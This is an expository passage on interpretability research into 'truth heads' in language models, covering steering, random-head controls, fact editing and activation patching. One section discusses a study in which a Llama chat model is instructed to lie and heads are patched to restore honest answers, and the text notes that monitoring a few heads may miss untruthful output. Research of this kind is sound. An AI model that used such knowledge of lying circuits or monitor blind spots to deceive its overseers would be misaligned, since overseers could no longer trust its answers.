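In the truth task, the model gets two statements that people have rated equally plausible, one true and one false, and picks the true one. In the plausibility task, it gets two statements with the same truth value, such as the false ones about Sydney and Cairo, and picks the one more people would believe. Both tasks have the same format, so heads that only help to choose between two options should affect both. The intact model should do well but not perfectly on each task, and the researchers should measure the log-odds of the correct answer rather than accuracy.

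The researchers would then choose two sets of heads. Set A contains the heads whose probes best separate true from false statements of equal plausibility. Set B contains the heads whose probes best separate plausible from implausible statements with the same truth value. The researchers should exclude heads that qualify for both sets. They must also use different statements for choosing heads and for measuring the damage.

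The two sets should also do the same amount of overall damage. *Reading Without a Reader* measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as an ablation changes the model's predictions. Let $P(u \mid x)$ be the intact model's probability for the next token $u$ after text $x$, and $P_S(u \mid x)$ its probability without the heads in set $S$. The damage is the average over many texts of

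$$\sum_u P_S(u \mid x) \log \frac{P_S(u \mid x)}{P(u \mid x)}$$

The researchers could measure overall damage on ordinary text, which favours neither task. If removing A did more damage than removing B, they could remove fewer of A's heads. Matching the overall damage makes it easier to see a difference in the kind of damage. In their study of artificial aphasia, Roll and colleagues draw a related distinction between how many symptoms a lesion causes and which ones.

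Let $L_t$ be the loss on truth and $L_p$ the loss on plausibility. A crossover requires both of the following differences to be positive, so its size is the smaller one:

$$C = \min\{L_t(A) - L_t(B),\; L_p(B) - L_p(A)\}$$

For the invented results above, $C$ is −0.5 in the first case, where one resource is enough, and 0.9 in the second. With real data, the researchers should first divide each difference by its standard deviation across random pairs of sets, so that neither task dominates because of its scale.

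A positive value of $C$ is not impressive by itself. If losses on the two tasks were unrelated, two random sets would produce a crossover in the predicted direction about a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore need to calculate $C$ for many random pairs from the same layers, with the same overall damage. If $k$ of $N$ random pairs have a value at least as large as that of the candidates, the p-value is

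$$\frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

The number of random sets of heads limits how strong the result can be. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) used 10 random sets of five heads, drawn from the same half of the model, as controls for heads that favour information in the prompt over the model's memory. The selected heads had a larger effect than all 10 sets in each of six model variants. The difference is clear, but 10 sets cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, for any one variant. With 1,000 sets, the lowest possible value is about 0.001. The test also needs many statements, because Huang's apparent difference between copying and addition shrank in a larger sample.

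The researchers should repeat the comparison at several levels of damage and in several models. A crossover that appears at only one level might come from a delicate balance like the one in Bullinaria's network. Removing likely backup heads along with each set would help exclude Chater's explanation that each task has a different fallback.

If removing A did more harm on both tasks, a single shared resource could explain the result, even if the difference were larger for truth. A reliable crossover would show that the heads in A contribute something that matters more for truth than for plausibility. That contribution might still be factual recall, because the truth task requires recalling that Canberra is the capital of Australia, while the plausibility task requires only information about what people tend to believe. Asking the damaged model to name the capital would help test this. If it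 could still name Canberra but could no longer identify the true statement, a failure of recall would be a poor explanation.

A one-way result could also be informative, depending on its direction. Suppose that removing B ruined plausibility judgements but left truth judgements intact. A model that judged truth by plausibility could not easily produce this pattern, just as KF's normal learning was hard to explain if all memories had to pass through the short-term store. Chater argues that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence when a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. Here, that class includes the hypothesis that the model has no signal for truth beyond how plausible a statement sounds.

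## Steering heads and what success shows

Removing heads tests whether a model needs them, while steering tests whether changing their activations can change what the model writes. Steering supplied Li and colleagues' main evidence that a few heads matter for truthfulness. They doubled one model's score on TruthfulQA by steering a few dozen of its 1,024 heads.

### How inference-time intervention works

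The method takes the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and adds one term to $z_l^h$, the vector of 128 numbers that head $h$ in layer $l$ computes:

$$z_l^h \;\longrightarrow\; z_l^h + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h$$

Here $\theta_l^h$ is the head's truth direction, scaled to length 1, and $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for every chosen head, so each head's activations move by the same number of their own standard deviations. For all other heads, $\theta_l^h$ is zero. The same shift applies at every token of the answer. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 after trying different values on a tenth of TruthfulQA.

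Fifteen standard deviations is a very large shift. Suppose a head's values for true and false answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the best cutoff between them is right 83.3% of the time, as the best head's probe was. The averages of the two curves are then about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so the shift is more than ten times the average difference between a true and a false answer.

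The added term is also the same for every text. It is a constant vector in each layer, which a user could store permanently in the model's weights, so it carries no information about which answer is correct. If the heads signal whether the text so far is true, adding a constant vector should signal that every text is true, and a model that judges statements should accept more falsehoods. To explain why the model writes more truths, we need a further assumption, such as that it continues a text more truthfully when the heads signal that the text is true. The model could also write more truths because the vector makes it more cautious.

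### The results from 2023

The main score on TruthfulQA multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to judge the answers. They describe Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a gain in truthfulness, but these figures are the combined score. The table also shows Vicuna, which, like Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The table's last column is the combined score divided by the share of true answers.

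| Model | Combined score | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% |

Alpaca's gain did not come from refusing to answer, but Vicuna became noticeably less informative. As steering strength increased in LLaMA, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell. Steering also made Alpaca worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity by about 43%.

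The steered model, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, answered that the pieces will break, instead of predicting seven years of bad luck. Eight of 22 answers about superstitions changed from false to true, and none changed from true to false. One of the eight is less impressive because the answer about stepping on cracks in the pavement only changed from breaking your mother's back to "you may break your leg".

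Steering changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked answers. Alpaca gave the highest probability to a true answer on 27.8% of questions before steering and 31.9% after. A change in answer style could explain this pattern at least as well as better knowledge of the facts. But the directions learned from TruthfulQA also improved LLaMA's results on three other benchmarks, raising its MMLU accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2%, so the benefit was not limited to TruthfulQA.

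Li and colleagues also compared several directions in the chosen heads of LLaMA, with the best strength for each:

| Direction | Combined score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Burns and colleagues' method, without truth labels | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of averages | 42.3% |

The probe's weights give the direction that best separates true from false answers, but steering along the difference between the true and false averages worked much better. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. Other studies also found that separation predicts steering poorly. Cai and colleagues selected heads using perfectly accurate probes, but steering those heads had no effect on some tasks. Ying and colleagues found that a general truth direction steered worse than narrower ones.

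Li and colleagues wrote that they "make no claims about mechanistically understanding" what the method does to internal representations, but they suggested that training on text gives a model knowledge of real-world truths even when it writes falsehoods. They also argued that the choice of heads matters, because steering all of them gave a combined score of only 35.4%, but they did not steer an equal number of random heads for comparison.

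### Selected heads against random heads

Wang and Veitch ran that comparison on Alpaca. They steered the 16 heads with the best probes, then 16 random sets of 16 heads, each at a range of strengths. The selected heads produced clearly better combined scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch noticed a flaw in this seemingly strong evidence that the selected heads are special. The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the push. In a head whose activations barely differ between true and false answers, the difference of averages is mostly noise. The method scales this noise up to a full-sized push, which moves the head's activations a long way in a nearly random direction. Li and colleagues had already found that random directions do almost nothing even in the best heads. The random heads may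 therefore have failed because they were pushed in bad directions, and a fair comparison has to use the best available push for each set of heads.

To find that push, Wang and Veitch trained it. They paired true and false answers to the same question, which gave 6,560 training pairs. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the edited model's. For a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, training minimizes the sum over all pairs of

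$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

This objective, called IPO, comes from methods for training models on people's preferences. It raises the log-odds of the true answer over the false one by a target of $1/(2\tau)$ and penalizes overshooting, which limits how much the edit distorts the model. With $\tau = 0.1$, the smallest value Wang and Veitch used, the target is 5, so the odds of the true answer should become about 148 times as high.

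They restricted the edit to a rank-one update, a change to a weight matrix that adds a multiple of a single vector to the matrix's output. Let $o_l$ be the joined outputs of all 32 heads in layer $l$, before the model maps them back to the residual stream. For a chosen set of heads $S$, the edit adds

$$\langle a_l, o_l \rangle \sum_{h \in S} Q_l^h\, b_l^h$$

to the stream, where $Q_l^h$ maps the head's vector back to full size. The trained vector $b_l^h$ plays the part of the truth direction in head $h$, and the weighted sum $\langle a_l, o_l \rangle$ sets the strength of the push for each token. Setting $b_l^h$ to zero for every head outside $S$ confines the push to the chosen heads.

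When Wang and Veitch trained such an edit across every attention head, the model became almost perfectly truthful and informative, far more so than with the original method. Training the edit on only the 16 selected heads worked about as well. But training it on 16 random heads often worked just as well, even though those same random heads had performed badly in the first comparison.

Editing sixteen heads might be flexible enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as the edit across all heads. If the sample is representative, between 70 and 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would work this well. None of the five had high probe accuracy, so a head doesn't need an accurate probe to control truthfulness on this benchmark. This doesn't show that accurate probes are a disadvantage, because few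 heads have them.

### Random heads in later studies

Choosing heads by probe accuracy remains common. *IDEEA* (2026), a method that adapts steering to each input, describes heads with accurate probes as clearly encoding the concept. Later comparisons with random heads have had mixed results. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of artificial reasoning problems, heads chosen for how well they separated correct from incorrect reasoning steered no better overall than random heads. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) improved models' judgements of where objects lie relative to each other by steering between one and 12 heads, and steering random heads did not reproduce the gains. However, that comparison did not search for the best edit to the random heads, so they may have been at the same disadvantage as in Wang and Veitch's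 first experiment.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026) avoided this handicap in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* by steering where heads attend, which requires no estimated direction. They showed a grid of four pictures to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images, and forced 100 heads to attend to one of the pictures. They measured how much more likely the correct answer became when the heads attended to the right picture instead of a wrong one. None of 12 sets of heads, each selected for attending to relevant parts of images, steered the model significantly better than random heads from the same layers. Results for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with only one random set would have been almost worthless.

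When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped heads from attending to the image at all, blocking two of the selected sets harmed recognition by 17 to 19 standard deviations more than the average for 250 random sets. Heads can therefore be unusually important for a task and still be no better than random ones for steering. Even though random heads can steer Alpaca, the selected heads may play a special part in its normal processing.

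### What an optimized edit can show

Defenders of truthful heads can reply that an optimized edit may add new behaviour to a model and so reveal little about what a head normally does. The design of Wang and Veitch's edit supports this reply. They describe restricting the vectors $b_l^h$ to the chosen heads, but not $a_l$, which sets the edit's strength using the outputs of all the heads in the layer. An edit through a head that carries no information about truth could therefore rely on information from other heads. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could be constant instead, which would remove this possibility.

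An edit could also succeed without using any information about truth. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier could partly separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones by wording alone, so training might teach a model to write in the manner of the true answers. Many heads could probably deliver such a change. Each head can write any vector in a 128-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If that part were randomly oriented, the closest vector in it to any given direction would have a cosine similarity with that direction of about

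$$\sqrt{\frac{128}{4096}} \approx 0.18$$

A head could therefore push the stream along any direction by writing a vector about 5.7 times as long as the push itself, but this would also move the stream a long way perpendicular to that direction. Training may find a vector whose perpendicular part does little harm.

The reply successfully challenges the conclusion that truth has no special location in the model. But it doesn't restore the original evidence, because steering with the original method also reveals little about what a head normally does. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' contributions, so adding the same vector directly to the residual stream at that point, without touching any head, would have the same effect. Successful steering therefore shows how later layers respond to a vector, and the head matters only as the place where the researcher found that vector.

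The selected heads still have a modest point in their favour. Their directions come from differences between true and false answers that arise naturally in the model, whereas a trained vector need not resemble anything the head normally produces. Later layers also respond to shifts along those directions. But this evidence supports the claim that the model uses the heads' information only if smaller shifts, within the normal range, also change its answers.

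Wang and Veitch's optimized edits still worked slightly better on the selected heads than on random ones when the test was multiple choice, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to given answers. The heads might therefore affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence for localization even in that limited sense.

How much the result matters depends on how the heads will be used. For steering, it may be enough that these heads work, even if others would work too. Detecting untruthful answers by watching a few heads requires much more, because a change elsewhere in the model could make its answers less truthful without showing up in those heads.

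### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

A similar dispute about individual facts began earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, on 652 facts it knew. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. They then edited the MLP weights in one layer to make the model assert a falsehood, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

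The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed, though it should have if edits worked best where the model stored the fact. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

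These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. The average success score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer despite the same noise that tracing uses. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information stored in another. On this view, tracing and editing measure different things, and a successful edit does not support a claim about where the model normally stores a fact.

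Tracing may also be an unreliable way to locate facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Some results for other kinds of model are more favourable. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better in layers with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found that the best layers for tracing and editing partly overlapped in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

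The most important challenge concerns what counts as a successful edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that choosing where to edit with methods like causal tracing often worked no better than updating the whole model. They then trained probes to predict which sport an athlete plays and edited the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. These edits held up better when they asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form or tried to retrain the models on the original facts. Probes can therefore help find a good place to edit, at least for whole layers and facts about athletes.

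In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models in a way that let them know which weights held the information. The models learned invented people's personal details, and each group of profiles could change only a fixed, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used several methods to make a 1-billion-parameter model forget some of the email addresses. The best standard method suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a method that was given the right weights, yet the weights the standard method changed matched the true location hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.515). When the researchers later trained the models on other people's details, the fewest original addresses leaked after the method that was given the right weights. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to leaks.

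This experiment shows that information can have a definite location even when edits elsewhere change the output almost as well, so the success of random heads is not evidence that truth has no location. It also suggests a better comparison than the immediate effect on TruthfulQA. Researchers could make equally strong edits through selected and random heads, train both models further on unrelated text, and compare how much of the improvement in truthfulness survives. If the edits through the selected heads lasted longer or carried over better to new kinds of question, that would be some evidence that those heads are special.

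### Electrical stimulation of the brain

Neurosurgeons face the same problem when they stimulate the cortex of awake patients to find the areas that an operation must spare. *Standardized Localization of Intraoperative Direct Electrical Stimulation Sites in Awake Brain Surgery* calls stimulation the widely recognized gold standard for mapping brain functions, but acknowledges that its mechanism is poorly understood. Borchers, Himmelbach and colleagues had already questioned whether stimulation deserves that status in *Direct electrical stimulation of human cortex* (2012).

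The effects of steering a head are hard to interpret because they spread, as they do when a brain area is stimulated. Shelchkova, Downey and colleagues (2023), in *Microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex evokes task-dependent, spatially patterned responses*, found that stimulating the part of the human cortex that handles touch also produces responses in the motor cortex. If the patient's hand then moved, that would not show that the touch area normally controls the hand. Steering an attention head likewise takes effect through later layers, and the processing that produces a truthful answer may happen entirely in those layers. According to *Functional Topography of Auditory Areas Derived From the Combination of Electrophysiological Recordings*, stimulation locates functions more reliably in primary sensory areas than in association areas, where it activates whole networks. Answering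 truthfully requires recalling facts, weighing alternatives and choosing words, so it is probably more like the functions of association areas.

Strong stimulation can also replace a cell's natural activity instead of adding to it, an effect called neural hijacking. Inference-time intervention only adds a constant to a head's output, so it leaves the natural variation in that output intact. But the model rescales the residual stream before each later step, so adding a large constant can shrink everything else in the stream.

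Stimulation can still be informative if it produces an effect that also occurs naturally. In *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior*, Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues (2014) discuss earlier experiments in which stimulation made groups of muscles contract together in patterns similar to those of natural movements. They also note doubts about the method, which stem partly from its use of long trains of strong pulses.

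Researchers could check candidate truth heads in a similar way by limiting the push to about 1.4 standard deviations, the typical difference between true and false answers in the best head, and seeing whether the model's answers still improve. They could also compare the unsteered model's answers when a head's output happens to be high or low along the truth direction. If answers are more truthful both after small pushes and when the output is naturally high, the steering effect probably reflects something the model normally does. If only a push of 15 standard deviations works, the head may have no part in the unsteered model's truthful answers.

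## Moving a head's state into another context

Steering with a fixed vector reveals little about what a head's own output means. A stricter test is to patch in the output the head produced on a different text. If the head's state means "this is false", moving it from "The city of Paris is in Canada" into a run on "The city of Rome is in Italy" should make the model treat the sentence about Rome as false. The model should then answer "FALSE" when asked for a verdict and "TRUE" when told to lie.

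The test is hard to pass because the patch must cause a different predicted change in each context. The result is also easy to misread, because a head's state on the Canadian sentence may carry information about Paris, Canada or the word the model is about to write, and a patch moves all of this together. The result therefore means little without controls that move everything except the property in question.

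### Four kinds of evidence that can come apart

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined whether heads that pass the easier tests also pass this one. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, ordering dates, adding or subtracting clock times, and classifying numbers as odd, even or prime. None concerned truth, so the results bear on truth heads only by showing how far the other kinds of evidence can be trusted.

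The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. With factual recall as a sixth, comparison task, this gave 18 combinations of model and task. Quirke set each head to zero and measured the fall $\Delta_f(h)$ in the log-probability of the correct answer on every task $f$. A head's selectivity for a task is

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

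Quirke then removed each task's five most selective heads together. In 13 of the 18 combinations, this clearly harmed the target task more than any other. Two more sets were selective but did broader damage, and three were not selective. Removing the heads chosen for arithmetic in Mistral, for example, lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.951 on arithmetic and 0.953 on another task.

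A simple classifier also identified the task from the selected heads' combined outputs, with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. However, random heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well, so this information was not specific to the selected heads.

Next came a test of repair. Quirke removed a head and then restored its original output, either only while the model read the prompt or only at the answer. If removal causes damage $D$ and damage $D'$ remains after the restoration, the share repaired is

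$$\frac{D - D'}{D}$$

The clock-time task in Qwen looked especially promising. Removing its five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens undid 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer undid only 6%. The head's output evidently mattered while the model was processing the question, when it would have to register whether to add or subtract.

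Quirke then moved the head's state from a question that required adding hours into one that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. It rose slightly more, by 1.338 (3.8 times as likely), when the two questions required the same operation and differed only in their surface form. Other answers in the same format also rose, including impossible ones. The patch had therefore carried over general features of the source question rather than the operation. The head is in the first layer and receives only the original token vectors, which fits this explanation.

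Quirke used four controls:

| State patched into the target prompt | What a similar effect would mean |
|---|---|
| From a prompt with the same operation but a different surface form | The patch moves general context |
| From a prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The effect is tied to the answer or is a general disturbance |
| From the target prompt itself | The patching procedure disrupts the model |
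| A random change of the same size | Any change this large would do |

A successful transfer had to beat these controls and change which answer the model ranked first. The controls were needed because a patch can change the answer just by disrupting the model, and the ranking requirement was needed because a patch can shift probabilities without changing the top answer. Patching five heads in Mistral's comparison task changed the top answer on 9.9% of prompts and lowered accuracy from 73% to 64.5%. But patching in states from prompts with the same correct answer lowered accuracy even more, from 72.5% to 60%, so the patch disrupted the model more than it redirected it.

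Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that repaired most of the damage when restored at the prompt. None transferred cleanly. One Llama head repaired all the damage on the number-classification task, but moving its state raised the source answer by only 0.001. Another repaired 0.95 of the damage on comparisons, but moving its state made the source answer less likely.

### How much a failed transfer proves

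A head might carry "add" and still fail this test, because the target question involves subtraction and the unpatched heads can still carry that information. A failure is therefore informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when there is one.

Quirke checked this in two ways. The first used a function vector, which represents a task and is extracted from examples of it. Adding one when the prompt didn't specify the task raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, adding the same vector never worked. The vector could therefore supply a missing instruction, but this experiment gave no evidence that it could override an explicit one.

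The second check used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract single digits. Quirke trained it three times, and in one of the three models the operation had a compact representation in the residual stream. Changing that representation raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random change of the same size. The other two models had no strong representation of this kind, so they provided no test of the method. Overriding an instruction is therefore possible in principle, but neither check moved the output of an attention head in a large model.

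A further experiment tried to switch the operation inside longer calculations such as $(a+b)\times c$. Quirke added a residual-stream direction that separated addition from subtraction, and Qwen produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts in each direction. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109$$

which rules out a large effect of that direction, at least where the added vector was strong enough to disturb the output. In one of the two directions it barely did.

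Quirke therefore concludes that the four kinds of evidence are separable, but does not conclude that transferable states are absent. The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task, each task had 25 items in fixed wording, and most of the head transfers had no confidence intervals. This evidence is enough to show that necessity, decoding and repair do not imply a portable meaning, but too limited to show how often that inference fails.

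### Truth directions that work on another subject

Transfer experiments on truth began with the residual stream. Marks and Tegmark gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same statement about Toronto. The model's output moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced a group of activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt.

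A changed verdict doesn't show that the copied activations encode truth. The state at "Toronto" doesn't mean "true", but copying the group at the name still changes the verdict, probably because the model then processes a different city. The group at the end of the prompt already encodes the verdict, since converting its activations directly into words gives "true" and "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for truth in the remaining group, at the statement's last word and the full stop.

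They tested this idea by changing the subject. They found truth directions from statements about cities and applied them to statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Each direction was just long enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one, as judged by the probe. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. The effect of adding the direction to false statements is

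$$\frac{D_{\text{false}}^{*} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

where the star marks the altered runs. A value of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. The opposite experiment subtracted the direction from true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
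|---|---|---|
| City statements, probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| City statements, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Plain and negated city statements, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The intervention's success on Spanish words is good evidence against the explanation that it moved information about particular cities. The last row is more troubling, because its direction came from nonfactual text that ended in either a very likely or a less likely token, yet it had much of the effect of a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that the truth of the Spanish statements correlated at 0.95 with the likelihood the 70-billion-parameter model assigned them.

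Negated translations would provide the missing control, because the correlation for them was −0.89. Adding a truth direction to a false negated statement should still push the verdict towards "TRUE", while adding a likelihood direction should have no effect or push it towards "FALSE".

The experiment also needs a control for the answer word. Marks and Tegmark took their directions from statements that didn't ask for a verdict, which makes it less likely that the directions just represented the word "TRUE". But in every test prompt, "TRUE" was the right label for a true statement. A control could use example prompts that label true statements "B" and false ones "A", then swap the letters. A truth direction should shift the answer toward whichever letter stands for true. Even if the direction passed this test, the result would apply to the residual stream at the end of a statement and would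 not show which heads wrote the information there.

### Forty-six heads and an instruction to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, moved the states of individual heads. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model either to be honest or to lie, and asked whether simple statements were true. With one pair of prompts, its accuracy on scientific facts was 96.2% when told to be honest and 4.4% when told to lie. An accuracy so far below 50% means the model could tell true from false and was reversing its answers.

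To find the responsible heads, they copied the outputs of all the heads in five neighbouring layers from the honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 tokens. They then left out one head at a time on a sample of 50 statements, which lowered accuracy for only 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's total. Copying just these 46 made the lying model 83.0% accurate on scientific facts, compared with 64% for all the heads in the five layers. Copying in the opposite direction cut the honest model's accuracy to 19.5%.

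Patching the same heads also raised accuracy on other subjects and prompts, though unevenly. Accuracy rose from 4.5% to 68.8% on cities but only from 19.7% to 40.2% on inventions. With a different instruction to lie and a different opening for the answer, the patched model reached 98.1% on scientific facts, close to the honest model's 99.4%. Campbell and colleagues did not report a control that patched 46 random heads from the same layers.

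This experiment could not have found a head that encodes only the truth of the statement. The honest and lying runs contain the same statement, so such a head would have much the same state in both, and copying it would change almost nothing. The 46 heads must therefore carry something that depends on the instruction. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a signal for truth, for intent or for the answer tokens.

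Changing both the statement and the instruction would separate these possibilities. Suppose the target run has an instruction to lie about a true statement, so that the model answers "FALSE" without a patch. The table gives the answer that each account predicts after a patch from three different sources:

| The heads carry | Source: honest, true statement | Source: honest, false statement | Source: lying, false statement |
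|---|---|---|---|
| The statement's truth | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| The instruction | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
| The answer | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |

Campbell and colleagues' main experiment corresponds to the first column, where the expected result is the same whether the heads carry the instruction or the answer. In the other columns, the expected results differ. A set of heads that carried both the truth and the instruction would also produce the results in the last row, so researchers should also patch smaller groups of heads and change the answer labels.

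In the same study, Campbell and colleagues trained probes on each head's output in honest runs and tested them in lying runs. In the early to middle layers, many probes still worked, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, many gave the wrong label almost every time, with accuracies as low as 10%. The heads whose probes still worked carry a signal that stays the same when the answer changes, so they are more promising candidates for truth heads than heads chosen for switching the answer.

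### Patches that open an unused pathway

Copying a head's whole state moves a lot of unrelated information, so it is tempting to copy only the direction that seems to matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

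Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the state from a run on 5, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the effect we would expect from a direction that carries the input, but the patch works by using the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the normally inactive second unit.

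Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect when GPT-2 small completed the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction to encode the order of the names, then measured the percentage by which patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| Part patched | One MLP layer | Residual stream |
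|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP state even strengthened the correct answer slightly. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful to the model's computation. They also argue that unused pathways explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

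Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such patches occur but reject the word "illusion". They argue that, by the same test, even the third hidden unit would count as an illusion, though it plainly carries the input. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a patch along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

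That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patches with vectors of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives the hidden state $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line as the third unit's shortened vector. The toy network can therefore be used to explain how the problem arises, but not to show that the test detects it.

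Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. They regard the MLP patch as having found nothing, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a signal, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize an experiment that trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, because such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer. The same objection applies equally to a patch that turns "TRUE" into "FALSE".

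Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to recognize inflated effects without deciding what counts as an illusion. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and target states, $w$ the sensitivity of the output to each number in the state, and $P$ the projection onto the part being patched. For small changes,

$$\langle w, \Delta\rangle = \langle w, P\Delta\rangle + \langle w, (I-P)\Delta\rangle$$

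The effect of the whole state is the sum of the effects of its parts, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the other way. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did, so the rest must have moved it back by about twice the whole effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the model's normal effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They recommend comparing any trained direction with a patch of the whole state.

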